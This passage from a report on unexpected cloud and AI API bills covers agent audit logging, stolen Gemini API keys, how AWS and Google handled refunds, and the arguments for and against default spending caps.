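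Many companies would struggle with the fourth step. In a Palo Alto Networks survey reported by Pogorelec, 40 per cent of organisations had been unable to reconstruct an agent's actions, and 53 per cent of engineers logged agents' actions under their own identities. Companies should also keep records outside the provider's account. In *Urgent Request for Remediation and Compensation Plan*, a customer describes receiving a notice that Google had suspended their project for "abusive activity consistent with hijacking". The customer then had to ask Google which services the attacker had used and which credentials were involved.

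### Who pays the bill

AWS cut the DN42 operator's bill by 71 per cent, from $6,531.30 to $1,894, even though nobody had stolen anything and the operator had given the agent full access. For the small company in Mexico that reported $82,314 in charges from a stolen Gemini key, a Google representative's first response suggested that the charges would stand, according to Tom's Hardware's *Gemini API key thief racks up $82,314 in charges*. Tech Newsday's *API key breach triggers $82K Gemini bill for developer team* (2026) reported on 5 March that the company had not received any adjustment, and no later outcome appears to be public.

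These two cases don't show that AWS is more generous, because one outcome was negotiated and the other was a first answer, and the second sum is more than twelve times the first. The Register's *Google users fight for refunds as unauthorized API usage bills soar* describes another Google customer, who received a $3,000 charge, saw another $5,000 five minutes later and had paid $10,138 by the time he shut the API down. Nearly all of it was for video and image generation, which he had never used. Google told him it had found no evidence of fraud, and it had not agreed to a refund when the article was written.

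Other customers report similar trouble. In *Stuck for 60 days with $19,000 bill due to Gemini privilege escalation*, a customer was still waiting after two months. The customer with the $213 bill says Google confirmed the use was unauthorised but would not refund the charge. These forum posts can't show how often Google gives refunds, because people who get one quickly have little reason to post.

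Google bases its position on the cloud industry's principle of shared responsibility, under which the provider secures its systems and the customer secures its credentials. That is fair when a developer publishes a secret key, but much less fair when the customer followed Google's own advice. In the $19,000 claim, the key was an old map key that Google had told developers not to treat as secret.

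Customers can't count on a refund. Google still bills for anything used before a spending cap takes effect, according to InfoQ's *Google Cloud Spend Caps Reach General Availability with API and Monthly Resets* (2026). Google has offered to repay victims of attacks that used their accounts to mine cryptocurrency, as Weiss reported in *Google Cloud says it will reimburse customers up to $1 million* (2023). Stolen model calls are a different kind of misuse, so customers should check whether any such protection covers them before relying on it.

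A refund request should show that the problem is over. In *Good news AWS FML refund*, a customer quotes AWS support as asking him to find the cause of the charge, stop the services and prevent a repeat before it would consider an adjustment. He cut back the logging that had caused most of the cost and asked again, and AWS refunded $912.62 two days later. Customers who buy through an organisation may have to make the request through it. The University of Illinois' *Amazon Web Services (AWS), Cost Control Best Practices* tells users to email the university's cloud team, which investigates and deals with AWS for them.

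### Should providers stop unusual spending by default?

Willison (2026) argues in *We're going to need default hard budget caps on pretty much everything* that every service that charges by use should cut customers off at a set amount unless they tick a box to remove the cap. Coding agents make it easy to start a program that spends money, and a warning email sent at midnight won't stop the spending before someone reads it in the morning. Willison expects most businesses to prefer errors to a surprise bill of $10,000 or more.

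The $82,314 theft supports this view. The company normally spent $180 a month, so a stop set at ten times that amount would have triggered at $1,800. Even if the stop had taken effect ten minutes late, the bill would have been about $2,100 at the theft's average rate. Only the provider can apply such a stop to a stolen key, because the thief's calls never pass through the customer's gateway.

The argument against a spending cap is that stopping a service can do more damage than the bill. *Cloudflare Spend Limits for a Workers Fleet* (Dubey, 2026) describes five websites that shared one account at Cloudflare, a company that hosts and delivers websites. In October, they used up the account's free allowance for image processing, and image requests began to fail. By Dubey's figures, processing 25,000 images a month would have cost $10. A quota caused these errors, but a spending cap would have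 shown visitors the same ones. Dubey now plans to rely mainly on alerts, with one high limit to stop a runaway program.

Providers also can't easily tell theft from legitimate growth. A shop's traffic may rise tenfold after a television appearance, and a new customer has no past usage to compare against. If one in a thousand of a provider's million customers legitimately grows that fast in a given month, automatically freezing their accounts would interrupt a thousand healthy businesses.

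*A billing alert is not a spending limit* (Heaton, 2026) treats the spending-limit setting as a choice between a stopped service and a growing bill, which only the customer can make. That is right for customers who make the choice, but many never open the settings and are left with the default. The argument for a default cap is strongest for small accounts and experiments, which lose little if the service stops and could lose a great deal if it doesn't. If a provider notices odd spending on an established live service, it would do better to slow the calls and phone the customer before cutting anything off.

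The new controls mostly leave the decision to customers. Baker counts five spending controls that large AI and cloud companies introduced between 18 June and 26 August 2026. Nambi (2026), a product manager at Google, announced the company's cloud spending caps in July, citing the unpredictable cost of AI prompts as a reason. Each cap covers one service in one project, and only four services are eligible. The caps don't cover ordinary virtual machines, so they would not have stopped an order like the one in the DN42 incident.

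AWS pauses a whole project when it reaches its monthly limit, but the feature is still available only to a limited number of customers. Heaton notes that AWS designed it for experiments and accepts its use in live services only where a brief pause would do no harm. The hosting company Vercel comes closer to Willison's proposal. According to Vercel's *Spend Management*, once a customer sets a spending amount, the company pauses all of the team's live sites when spending reaches that amount, unless the customer has switched the pause off. Visitors then see an error, and someone has to restart each site by hand, even after raising the limit.
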